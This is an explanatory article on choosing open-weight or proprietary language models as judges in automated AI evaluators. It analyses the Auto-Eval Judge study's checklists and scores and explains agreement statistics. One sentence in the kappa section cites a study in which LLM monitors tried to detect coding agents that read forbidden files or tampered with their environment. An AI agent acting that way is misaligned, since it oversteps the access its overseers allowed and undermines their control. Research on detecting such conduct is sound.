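# Choosing an Open-Weight or a Proprietary Model for an Automated Evaluator: What Agreement Scores Miss and Judge Logs Show

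## What an automated evaluator does and where the judge model fits

An automated evaluator is a system that decides whether another AI system, the actor, did its task well. Its main component is the judge model, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that reads the actor's work and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these verdicts to rank models, filter training data and reward models during training. A bad evaluator can therefore distort rankings and training as well as individual grades.

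*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gave Magentic-One, an actor that can browse the web and run code, a question from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants. The question asks which city the Vietnamese specimens described by Kuznetzov and covered in a 2010 paper by Nedoshivina ended up in, and it requires only the city name, without abbreviations. Magentic-One answered "St. Petersburg", which is the right city but abbreviates "Saint". A strict grader fails this answer, while a relaxed one might accept it.

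### Why a language model does the grading

Human judgment is still the standard for work like this, but it is slow. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts graded three coding agents on 55 software tasks with a total of 365 requirements. The experts needed 86.5 hours, including the time they spent debating to reach a consensus. An automated evaluator did the same work in about two hours for $30.58. The experts would have cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour, a low rate for an AI expert.

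Ordinary code is even cheaper but rigid. A program that accepts only the exact string "Saint Petersburg" would work for the example question, but it would reject "Saint Petersburg, Russia". Essays often have no reference answer to compare with. BLEU and ROUGE, the traditional metrics for translations and summaries, score a text by its similarity to a reference. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) write in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that such methods often miss meaning and break when the phrasing changes.

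*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. A year later, Zhuge and colleagues built an evaluator for agents, which are systems that work through many steps with tools. The evaluator was itself an agent, and it matched the human consensus on about 90% of requirements, compared with about 70% for a simpler judge.

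### One call or many

The simpler design is the single-call judge, which only reads an output and gives a verdict. You et al. write it as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is anything else the builder supplies (instructions, a scoring guide, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge may compare two answers or score one answer alone.

For the specimen question, a single-call judge would receive the task and the words "St. Petersburg". It can't open Nedoshivina's paper, so unless the builder supplies the answer, its verdict on the city depends on what the judge model learned about insect collections in training. Having the relevant knowledge may not be enough either. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded elementary math problems it could solve on its own, because the wrong answers it was grading misled it. In a small test on math questions, it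 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a single-call judge by design still depends on what the builder puts in the prompt.

You and colleagues define an evaluator as agentic when at least one step obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reassesses a judgment in light of another check's findings, and the result feeds into what follows. A fixed sequence of checks qualifies, but asking the same question five times and taking a vote does not. In their notation, the evaluator starts from a state s₀, which holds the work and any initial context. At each step t, it takes an action aₜ, such as opening a file, gets back a result oₜ, and updates its state to sₜ₊₁. When it stops, at step T, it derives the verdict ŷ = g(s_T) from everything it has gathered.

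A common version of this has four stages. The evaluator writes a checklist, which is a list of yes-or-no questions that a good output must satisfy. It searches the actor's log, the record of what the actor did, for evidence on each question. It answers each question from that evidence. Then it decides. For the specimen task, the evaluator that Bhonsle and colleagues built wrote three questions, or checks:

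| Check | Evidence from the actor's log | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the actor answer with a city name? | A catalogue title that places the specimens in the Zoological Institute, St. Petersburg | Yes |
| Is the name free of abbreviations? | The actor's closing message, with "St. Petersburg" | No |
| Did the actor identify the city where the specimens are? | A sentence that places Kuznetzov's material in the collection of "ZISP" | Yes |

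The verdict was "no", a fail. The third row shows that the evidence alone was not enough to reach it. The passage doesn't name a city, so the judge model had to supply the fact that ZISP is in St. Petersburg.

Many papers call a checklist a rubric, but the term is broader. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as any structured set of explicit criteria, with yes-or-no questions as its most fine-grained, or "atomic", form. The appeal of yes-or-no questions is consistency. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes CheckEval, a study in which Lee and colleagues replaced graded scales with yes-or-no questions. Average agreement among twelve judge models rose by 0.45. The scores also still correlated strongly with human judgment, which matters because judge models can agree with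 each other and be wrong.

More structure doesn't always help. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of prompting a model to grade essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, one rubric in one prompt, did best, and splitting the criteria into parts consistently did worse than simpler approaches. Their methods varied how a model applies a rubric, so the result is evidence against splitting criteria for its own sake more than against gathering evidence. But You and colleagues, who compared five agentic evaluators on three benchmarks, also found the gains uneven.

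### One model, many jobs

In an agentic evaluator, "the judge model" covers several jobs: writing the checks, extracting the passages, answering the questions and weighing the answers. One language model may do all of them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists a single model, GPT-5.2, for its Universal Verifier, which follows a ten-step procedure to grade agents that operate websites.

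In this arrangement, an error in the first stage can make the verdict wrong even if every later stage works properly. Suppose the judge model had written only the first and third checks for the specimen task. The evidence stage would have searched for passages about the city and found them, and the answering stage would have correctly returned yes to both checks. With two yeses, the last stage would very likely have passed an answer that breaks the instructions. It could still have caught the problem, because it also receives the task description, but no item on the checklist would have covered it.

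A checklist can also have the opposite fault and include a criterion the task doesn't require. If the checklist had also required the name of the museum, a good answer of "Saint Petersburg" would have lost a point. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria and report that models introduce them frequently. They also found that a model that writes the checklist and scores the work in the same call tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did, so they generate the checklist from the task alone. They write that errors at this stage "cannot be easily corrected downstream". They attribute roughly half of the improvement in agreement with humans to better checklists alone, an estimate they call anecdotal.

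Zhuge and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave their evaluator a memory of its earlier judgments. They expected the memory to help, but it made the evaluator perform worse because one wrong judgment could lead to a series of others. Their best-performing version left the memory out.

Even with a sound checklist, a judge model can answer incorrectly. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a check required the actor to combine similar software tests into a single test that runs on many inputs. GPT-5.4 identified some tests that the actor had combined, missed the repetitive ones that remained, and answered yes. The paper also reports wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

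### Open-weight and proprietary models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Qwen3.5-27B or DeepSeek V4 Pro, and run it. The owner of a proprietary model, such as GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to the owner's service, usually for a fee. Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of proprietary models.

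"Open-weight" and "proprietary" describe models, and one company can offer both kinds. OpenAI, whose best-known models are proprietary, released the open-weight GPT-OSS family in August 2025. By then, according to the OECD's *AI openness*, more than half of all commercially available foundation models were open-weight. Open-weight models appeal to people building evaluators because they offer more control. A builder can train an open-weight judge further and run it on their own machines, which matters if the actor's logs contain, for example, medical records that can't go to a third party.

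People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a formal definition of open source AI, points out that open weights come without the training code and without the training data or a full account of it. Outsiders can run and adapt the finished model, but they can't reconstruct how it was made. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier wrote that most "open source" models, including Llama, are open source in name only. He also objected to the Initiative's own definition because it lets developers withhold some training data. Papers on evaluators mostly ignore this dispute. Bhonsle and colleagues, for instance, classify Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 as open source. They and others nearly always mean that the weights are available for download.

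### Who grades the grader

The evaluator grades the actor when it fails "St. Petersburg", and a person who checks whether that fail was correct grades the evaluator. It is easy to confuse the two when reading a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a good example, although the grading was rigid in a way more typical of code. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grading penalized "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the company fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%, so much of the actor's apparent weakness had come from the test.

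Each kind of grading has its own record. The actor's log holds the searches, web pages, code and messages that the actor produced while working toward its answer. In the work of Bhonsle and colleagues, it was generally more than 2,000 lines long. The judge log holds the checklist, the evidence, each answer with its reason, and any errors that the evaluator produced in reaching its verdict. The table above is a condensed judge log that quotes passages from the actor's log. Readers need the judge log to find out why the evaluator answered no.

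To validate an evaluator, people grade a sample of the actor's work and compare the evaluator's verdicts with their own. The resulting agreement score can be the share of verdicts that match, or a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. If a task has a reference answer or software tests, the human graders can use them. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to compare an evaluator's verdicts with those of experts in the field before using it.

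The human verdicts are not perfect either. Pairs of experts in the study by Zhuge and colleagues disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. One expert's first-round verdicts on one of the coding agents differed from the later consensus 23.77% of the time, while a majority vote of all three experts differed from it 6.01% of the time. So an evaluator that matches a single human grader 85% of the time may be doing about as well as another human would, which is the standard Rosset and colleagues use for their evaluator. Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Anthropic advises that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a good task, which they might not do with "St. Petersburg".

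An agreement score also measures only whether the final verdicts match. Suppose a human grader fails "St. Petersburg" because it is abbreviated. One judge model fails it for the same reason. Another never checks for abbreviations, but fails the answer because it wrongly decides that ZISP is in Moscow. Both get full credit for agreeing with the human, though the second would pass "St. Petersburg" if it had the right city. Qwen 2.5's scores made it appear to be the best model for Bhonsle and colleagues' evaluator, but after reading the judge logs, they concluded that it wrote worse checklists than GPT-4o. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a team that runs evaluators for an educational product. The team looked at individual examples as well as overall rates when it tested candidate judge models, and chose different models for different evaluators. Anyone choosing between judge models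 needs to know more than their agreement scores, whether the scores are similar or one is higher.

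## A test in which the highest-scoring model wrote worse checklists

When Bhonsle and colleagues published *Auto-Eval Judge* in August 2025, most evaluators that were themselves agents served a single domain, such as coding. They wanted one that could grade any kind of task. To choose the language model that would power it, they compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with two models that had open-weight versions, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The paper's appendix covers this trial in one short paragraph, two charts and three labeled rows of a table.

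### The four modules

The evaluator has four modules. The first, the Criteria Generator, reads the task description and writes the checklist, and a filter then removes unsuitable checks. According to the paper, the first version wrote too many "sanity checks", presumably questions that almost any attempt would pass. The checklist for the specimen question still has a check that comes close to this, on whether the actor answered with a city name. The Criteria Generator handles only text, so it can't write checks for a task that comes with a spreadsheet or a photograph.

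The Artifact Content Parser then searches the actor's log for evidence. An indexer cuts the log into chunks of 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and summarizes them. A retriever searches for the chunks relevant to each check using a cross-encoder, a model that reads a question and a passage together and scores how well they match. The paper calls these passages "proofs", but a chunk that short can contain the right sort of value without the lines that explain what the value refers to. The module also accepts only one log file and ignores anything else the actor produced.

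The third module, the Criteria Check Composer, sorts the checks by type and then answers them. For a logical check, the judge model reasons from the proofs and the actor's final answer. Factual and coding checks go to Magentic-One, which is also the actor in this study. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe it as a team of five agents in which an orchestrator plans and assigns the work and the others browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The evaluator can use these abilities to verify results, but a team that misread a web page while doing the task could misread it again while checking. Magentic-One wasn't used to check the question about ZISP in the specimen example, because the module treated that question as a logical one.

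Last, the Verdict Generator takes the answers and their reasons, along with the task description, and returns "yes" or "no".

Several of these modules use the judge model, so replacing GPT-4o with Qwen changes at least the checklist, the answers and the final decision together. A difference in scores between two models could come from any of these changes.

### Twenty-one tasks

The test used tasks drawn at random from two benchmarks. Ten came from GAIA, across its three levels of difficulty. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions, each with one short correct answer that usually takes some research to find. An easy one asks for the enrollment count of a clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website (the answer is 90). One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The actor has to identify the one who appears smaller,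 find the astronaut group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

GAIA works well for testing evaluators because people can determine whether an answer is right by comparing it with the reference answer. The benchmark's own scoring program does little more than match strings, but an evaluator without the reference answer must either redo some of the research or trust what it finds in the actor's log.

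The other eleven tasks came from BigCodeBench, whose tasks require Python code that uses particular software libraries. One task is to write a function that fills the gaps in a table with column averages, standardizes the numbers and returns a heatmap of the correlations. Most of the evidence for these tasks is the code itself, so the evaluator only has to read it to check, for example, whether the function draws the heatmap with the seaborn library.

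Magentic-One succeeded on 2 of the 10 GAIA tasks and 8 of the 11 coding tasks. The GAIA result is not surprising, since Fourney and colleagues reported a success rate of 38% on GAIA's test questions with their best configuration, and about 32% when GPT-4o powered all the agents that use a language model. Because most of the GAIA attempts failed and most of the coding attempts succeeded, an evaluator that hardly ever passes anything will look good on the GAIA set and bad on the coding set. Bhonsle and colleagues point out the imbalance in the GAIA sample and recommend balanced sets.

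They also used these tasks to develop the evaluator. They ran it, looked for its errors, fixed a module and ran it again. The better-known results in the paper's abstract compare the modular evaluator with a single-call GPT-4o judge. The paper reports that the modular evaluator's alignment with human verdicts was 4.76% higher on GAIA and 10.52% higher on BigCodeBench. These results don't help determine which model should power the evaluator.

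### What each model scored

The table in the appendix gives four figures for each run. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the human ones. Precision is the share of the evaluator's passes that deserved to pass. Recall is the share of successful work that the evaluator passed, and specificity is the share of failed work that it failed. The only version of the evaluator for which the table has results from both Qwen and Llama is v1d, the fifth of seven:

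| Judge model in v1d | Tasks | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | GAIA | 80% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 | GAIA | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Not labeled | GAIA | 70% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | BigCodeBench | 72.73% | 77.78% | 87.5% | 33.33% |
| Llama 3.2 | BigCodeBench | 36.36% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Not labeled | BigCodeBench | 54.55% | 66.67% | 75% | 0% |

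The paper doesn't identify the model that produced the unlabeled rows, but it was very probably GPT-4o. The text compares Qwen with GPT-4o, and apart from the single-call baseline, which has its own row, the table has nowhere else for GPT-4o's results. The study's central comparison uses one of these unlabeled rows, so the reader has to infer which model is being compared.

Qwen looks like the obvious choice on these figures. It had the highest accuracy of the three runs on the coding tasks, and it correctly identified both GAIA successes, which the other two runs missed. Llama matched Qwen's accuracy on GAIA only by marking all ten tasks as failures, which doesn't help anyone who needs to know when an actor has succeeded.

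Qwen led the unlabeled run by only one task on GAIA and two on BigCodeBench. The single-call GPT-4o judge scored 81.81% on BigCodeBench, higher than all three, by passing every task. Qwen was the highest-scoring model only for this version of the evaluator.

### What the authors found in the logs

When Bhonsle and colleagues looked more closely at the judge logs, they found that Qwen, which had seemed to perform best, had a significant weakness in reasoning and wrote worse checklist questions than GPT-4o. They give no further detail about this finding.

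A model could write worse checklists and still score highest. The last module may catch what the checklist missed. A poor checklist may also leave the verdict unchanged, for example when it omits a requirement that the actor happened to meet. With 21 tasks, a model could have a fair amount of such luck.

The paper is less clear about what "inferior" means. Qwen's checks may have skipped requirements, added ones the task never set, or tested trivial things. Elsewhere the paper shows some bad checks from a role-playing task about a vampire hunt, which test whether the agent really traveled to the village, but it doesn't attribute them to Qwen.

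### Seven versions and their faults

The evaluator's version history gives some separate evidence about how much the checklists matter. For each version, the authors recorded what they changed and the main fault they found afterward. The accuracy figures below come from the unlabeled rows.

| Version | What changed | Fault found afterward | GAIA | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | First implementation | Too many sanity checks | 70% | 27.27% |
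| v1a | Checklist generator | Missing or invalid evidence | 60% | 45.45% |
| v1b | Evidence retriever | Failures in verification | 60% | 45.45% |
| v1c | Check-answering module | Verdicts lacked context | 70% | 54.55% |
| v1d | Verdict generator | Wrong passes due to improper checklists | 70% | 54.55% |
| v2 | Checklist generator | Evidence from irrelevant parts of the log | 70% | 90.91% |
| v3 | Indexer and retriever | None listed | No result | No result |

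The authors worked down the pipeline. Once there were fewer pointless checks, they could see that the evidence was poor. After working on the evidence, they noticed problems in how the evaluator answered the checks. After v1d, they returned to the checklist.

By far the largest gain came with the second upgrade of the checklist generator, when accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 6 of 11 to 10 of 11. Version v2 passed all eight successful programs and rejected two of the three failures, while v1d had rejected none. If only the generator changed, as the version list suggests, this gain is better evidence that checklists affect verdicts than anything in the paper about Qwen. It is also consistent with Rosset and colleagues' experience with their own evaluator.

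On GAIA, however, the same upgrade changed none of the four figures. Accuracy stayed at 70%, and v2 still missed both of the actor's successes. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the fault recorded for v2 suggests a reason. On a coding task, the evaluator mostly needs to ask a good question, because the code is there to read, but on a GAIA task it can ask the right question and still receive a passage from the wrong part of the log. v3 has a rebuilt indexer and retriever, but the paper's table has no v3 results to show whether that helped.

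The 90.91% is also probably higher than the evaluator would score on new coding tasks. The authors tuned it by studying its errors on these same tasks, so some of their fixes may suit those eleven programs better than coding tasks in general. Fourney and colleagues measured this effect in Magentic-One using WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. Magentic-One completed 35.1% of the tasks they had used for debugging and 30.5% of the ones they had held back. They took the gap as a sign of at least mild overfitting.

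The version history also lists a fault for v1d, the version in which Qwen's checklists looked worse than GPT-4o's: improper checklists caused wrong passes. If the unlabeled runs used GPT-4o, then GPT-4o's checklists weren't good at that stage either. Qwen's checklists may well have been worse, but they didn't lead to more wrong passes. By the table's figures, each of the two runs wrongly passed four of the eleven failed tasks.

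### How much weight the finding can bear

Bhonsle and colleagues give no count of bad checks for either model, so a reader can't tell whether Qwen wrote two weak checklists or twenty. They don't show a Qwen checklist and a GPT-4o checklist for the same task, or report asking anyone to rate checklists without knowing which model wrote them. Blind rating matters because "inferior" is a judgment of quality, and people who expect one model to be better can easily find reasons to think so. The authors knew their system well, though, and may be right.

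The comparison may also have favored GPT-4o. By v1d, the authors had revised every module in response to errors, and if most of those errors came from GPT-4o runs, the revisions would have suited GPT-4o. Between v0 and v1d, the unlabeled runs improved from 3 correct coding verdicts to 6, while Llama fell from 6 to 4. These numbers are too small to settle the question, but they are what one would expect if the authors had fitted the evaluator to one model and then run it with another.

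That makes the missing Qwen run on v2 the most frustrating gap in the study. Version v2 improved the checklist generator, the module in which Qwen was supposed to be weak. If Qwen had still written poor checklists on v2, the case against it would be much stronger. If it had improved as much as the unlabeled run did, the problem would have been mostly in the instructions. The results table has no Qwen run on v2 or v3, so either is possible.

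The name "Qwen 2.5" also covers several models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven open-weight sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and two proprietary versions, Turbo and Plus. The paper doesn't specify which one the authors ran. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) likewise introduces text models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, and models of 11 and 90 billion that also accept images. If the authors compared GPT-4o with a small model running on a laptop, they learned something about small models but very little about open-weight models in general.

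The Qwen run may not have used only Qwen. The third module passes factual and coding checks to Magentic-One, whose default model is a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Bhonsle and colleagues don't say whether they replaced it. Replacing it everywhere would have been awkward, because Magentic-One's browsing agent works from screenshots and the standard Qwen 2.5 models read only text. So GPT-4o may have answered some of the checks and contributed to Qwen's score. This wouldn't affect the finding about checklists, because a different module writes them, but it makes the gap between Qwen's scores and its checklists harder to interpret.

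Other evidence on the same family of models is more favorable, but it concerns a different task. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long professional documents, tested three open-weight models as a cheap way to fill in existing checklists with information from a text. Qwen2.5-72B did best, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.1% against reference checklists that GPT-4o had filled in. That score measures closeness to GPT-4o more than correctness, though the paper also checked a portion of the references and found them over 90% faithful and complete. The result doesn't contradict Bhonsle and colleagues, because finding the answer to a given question is a different skill from deciding which questions to ask, and a model could easily be good at the first and mediocre at the second.

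The log finding is therefore a good reason for a builder to read a candidate model's checklists before adopting it because of its score. But the finding comes from one unspecified version of Qwen in one unfinished evaluator, so it can't support a ranking of these two models for other evaluators, let alone a general claim that proprietary models make better judges than open-weight ones.

Both models are also old. Alibaba has moved on to Qwen4 and released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter version in early December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The Qwen name has also become a poor guide to whether a model's weights are open. Stan reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) that the company did not release the weights of its November flagship, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships.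 OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining two dated versions of GPT-4o in its standard service on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. After that, anyone who learned which open-weight Qwen model the test used could still download it and inspect its checklists, but would have trouble producing new ones from GPT-4o for comparison.

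## How to read an agreement score

An evaluator that returns "pass" or "fail" can pass good work (a true pass), fail bad work (a true fail), pass bad work (a false pass), or fail good work (a false fail). A confusion matrix is a table of how often each outcome occurred. The usual agreement scores for pass-or-fail verdicts all come from these four counts, so a reader can work out any of those scores from the counts, and can often work out the counts from the scores alone.

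### Six scores from four counts

Since 2 of the actor's 10 GAIA attempts actually succeeded, only one set of counts fits the rates that Bhonsle and colleagues reported for Qwen 2.5: 2 true passes (TP), 2 false passes (FP), 6 true fails (TN) and no false fails (FN). "Positive" means a pass here, and n is the number of tasks.

| Score | Formula | Qwen 2.5 on GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 8/10 = 80% |
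| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 2/4 = 50% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 2/2 = 100% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 6/8 = 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 87.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.55 |

In the last row, p_o is the observed agreement, which is the same thing as accuracy, and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. To find p_e, imagine that the evaluator hands out as many passes as before but without looking at the work:

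p_e = (human passes × evaluator passes + human fails × evaluator fails) / n²

For Qwen this is (2 × 4 + 8 × 6) / 100 = 0.56, so chance alone would produce 56% agreement. Qwen's agreement is 24 points above chance, out of a possible 44, so its kappa is 24/44, or about 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative kappa means worse than chance.

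For Llama 3.2, which marked all ten GAIA attempts as failures, p_e is (2 × 0 + 8 × 10) / 100 = 0.80. That equals its accuracy, so its kappa is 0. Its precision is undefined, because it passed no attempts and the formula would divide by zero, but the paper reports 0%. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show that the software library scikit-learn returns 0, 1 or no number in this case, depending on one setting.

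The same arithmetic works for the other runs of version v1d, including the unlabeled one that was very probably GPT-4o:

| Judge model in v1d | Tasks | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | GAIA | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 80% | 87.5% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 | GAIA | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Not labeled | GAIA | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 70% | 43.8% | −0.15 |
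| Qwen 2.5 | BigCodeBench | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 72.7% | 60.4% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 | BigCodeBench | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 36.4% | 56.3% | 0.07 |
| Not labeled | BigCodeBench | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 54.5% | 37.5% | −0.28 |
| Always "pass" | BigCodeBench | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 72.7% | 50% | 0 |

A program that always prints "pass" would have matched Qwen's accuracy on the coding tasks and beaten it on F1, 84% to 82%. F1 is a popular score that combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it ignores correctly identified fails. Kappa and balanced accuracy both correctly rank Qwen above the program.

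They also put Qwen ahead of everything else in the table. Someone who switched to kappa because they suspected that accuracy missed Qwen's bad checklists would have become more convinced that Qwen was the right choice. No other formula would have helped, because they all use the same four counts.

### The pass share moves the score

The pass share, written π, is the proportion of items in a test set that truly pass. Accuracy depends on it directly:

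accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

If Qwen's GAIA rates of 100% recall and 75% specificity held on any set of tasks, its accuracy would be 80% when a fifth of the attempts should pass, 87.5% when half should, and 95% when four-fifths should. An evaluator that fails everything would score 80%, 50% and 20% on the same three sets. In the same way, a checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) can fail nearly everything and still score 89% accuracy when 90% of the outputs are flawed.

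If recall and specificity stay the same, changing the share of positive items changes kappa but not balanced accuracy. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 80% recall and 90% specificity throughout. When half the items were positive, kappa was 0.70 and precision was 89%. When one in a thousand was positive, kappa was 0.014 and precision was under 1%.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used language models to spot coding agents that overstep their limits. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on whether the agent had read files it shouldn't, but −0.01 on whether it had tampered with its environment. The paper attributes such negative scores largely to the rarity of the violations. When almost no items are violations, chance agreement is close to 100%, and disagreement on a few items can push kappa below zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings of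 legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges, calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation".

So two equally good evaluators may have kappas of 0.3 and 0.6 on different test sets. Comparing two candidates' kappas is safe only when both graded the same items against the same human verdicts.

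Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for dropping kappa altogether when choosing a judge model. Their reasoning starts from what most people want an evaluator for, which is to find out whether one actor succeeds more often than another. If an actor's true pass rate is x, the evaluator will report

y = recall × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

For two actors whose true pass rates differ by Δx, the reported difference is therefore

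Δy = (recall + specificity − 1) × Δx

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is J rescaled, (J + 1) / 2. On the coding tasks, Qwen's J was 0.875 + 0.333 − 1, or about 0.21. If that held in general, two actors whose real success rates were 20 points apart would appear about 4 points apart. On GAIA, Llama's J was 0, so every actor would have appeared equally successful.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked actors best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges' recall and false-pass rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so many of the judges were very poor. The gaps between the metrics could be different among the decent judges a builder would shortlist.

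One of Collot and colleagues' real examples is less clear-cut than they suggest. Two judges screened 1,000 responses containing 83 safety violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B had higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, though they also recommend looking at the separate error rates. A is probably the correct choice for comparing models, but a team that pays someone to investigate every alarm might reasonably want B.

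The argument also assumes that the evaluator makes errors at the same rate for every actor. If it is more lenient toward one actor, perhaps because that actor's answers are longer or more confident, its scores can show a difference between actors that doesn't exist. Arawjo (2026) simulated this bias in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that a high agreement score gives little protection. With ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest on many measures when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level often described as "almost perfect". With pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

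Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-graded sample to correct the evaluator's results. Suppose an evaluator passes 70% of 500 outputs. People then grade a random 50 of the 500 and pass 31, but the evaluator had passed 36 of the same 50. The evaluator is 10 points too lenient on the sample, so the simplest version of the method corrects the pass rate to 60%. The correction has its own margin of error, and the sample has to be random.

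### What 21 tasks can show

With 10 tasks in one set and 11 in the other, Qwen's 80% and 72.7% are rough estimates of how often it would agree with people on other tasks of the same kind. A confidence interval puts a range around such an estimate. For a proportion p from n items, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Judge model in v1d | Tasks | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
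|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | GAIA | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Not labeled | GAIA | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 | BigCodeBench | 8 of 11 | 72.7% | 43% to 90% |
| Not labeled | BigCodeBench | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 28% to 79% |

Many papers use a simpler formula than the Wilson interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both on simulated data and found that the simpler formula gives ranges that are too narrow on small sets. Even with 100 items, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When p is 0 or 1, the formula gives a range of zero width. Qwen caught both of the GAIA successes, so the formula gives a recall of 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 34% to 100%.

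Overlapping intervals don't settle which judge is better, though, because both judges graded the same tasks. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which exactly one judge was right, since the others don't show a difference between them. If the judges are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that was right, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided as the real one.

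Bhonsle and colleagues don't publish verdicts task by task, but their counts limit how often only one of the two runs could have been right. On the two GAIA attempts that deserved to pass, Qwen was right and the unlabeled run was wrong. On the eight that deserved to fail, Qwen made two mistakes and the unlabeled run made one, so only the unlabeled run was right on at least one task. On the coding tasks, Qwen was right about one more success and one more failure. The most favorable split for Qwen is therefore four tasks that only Qwen judged correctly and one that only the unlabeled run did. Five flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 12 times out of 32, for a p-value of 0.375. Any further disagreements between the two runs would have raised it. For small samples, Arawjo prefers a less cautious version of the test called mid-p, which gives 0.22 at best.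 Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

The test was too small to show whether the two models were equally good. Arawjo's software, evalstats, doesn't report statistics on fewer than 15 items, which would rule out both the GAIA set and the coding set if each were analyzed alone.

How many items would be enough? For a true gap of d between two judges, and a share q of items on which exactly one of them is right, the usual estimate is

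n ≈ (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²

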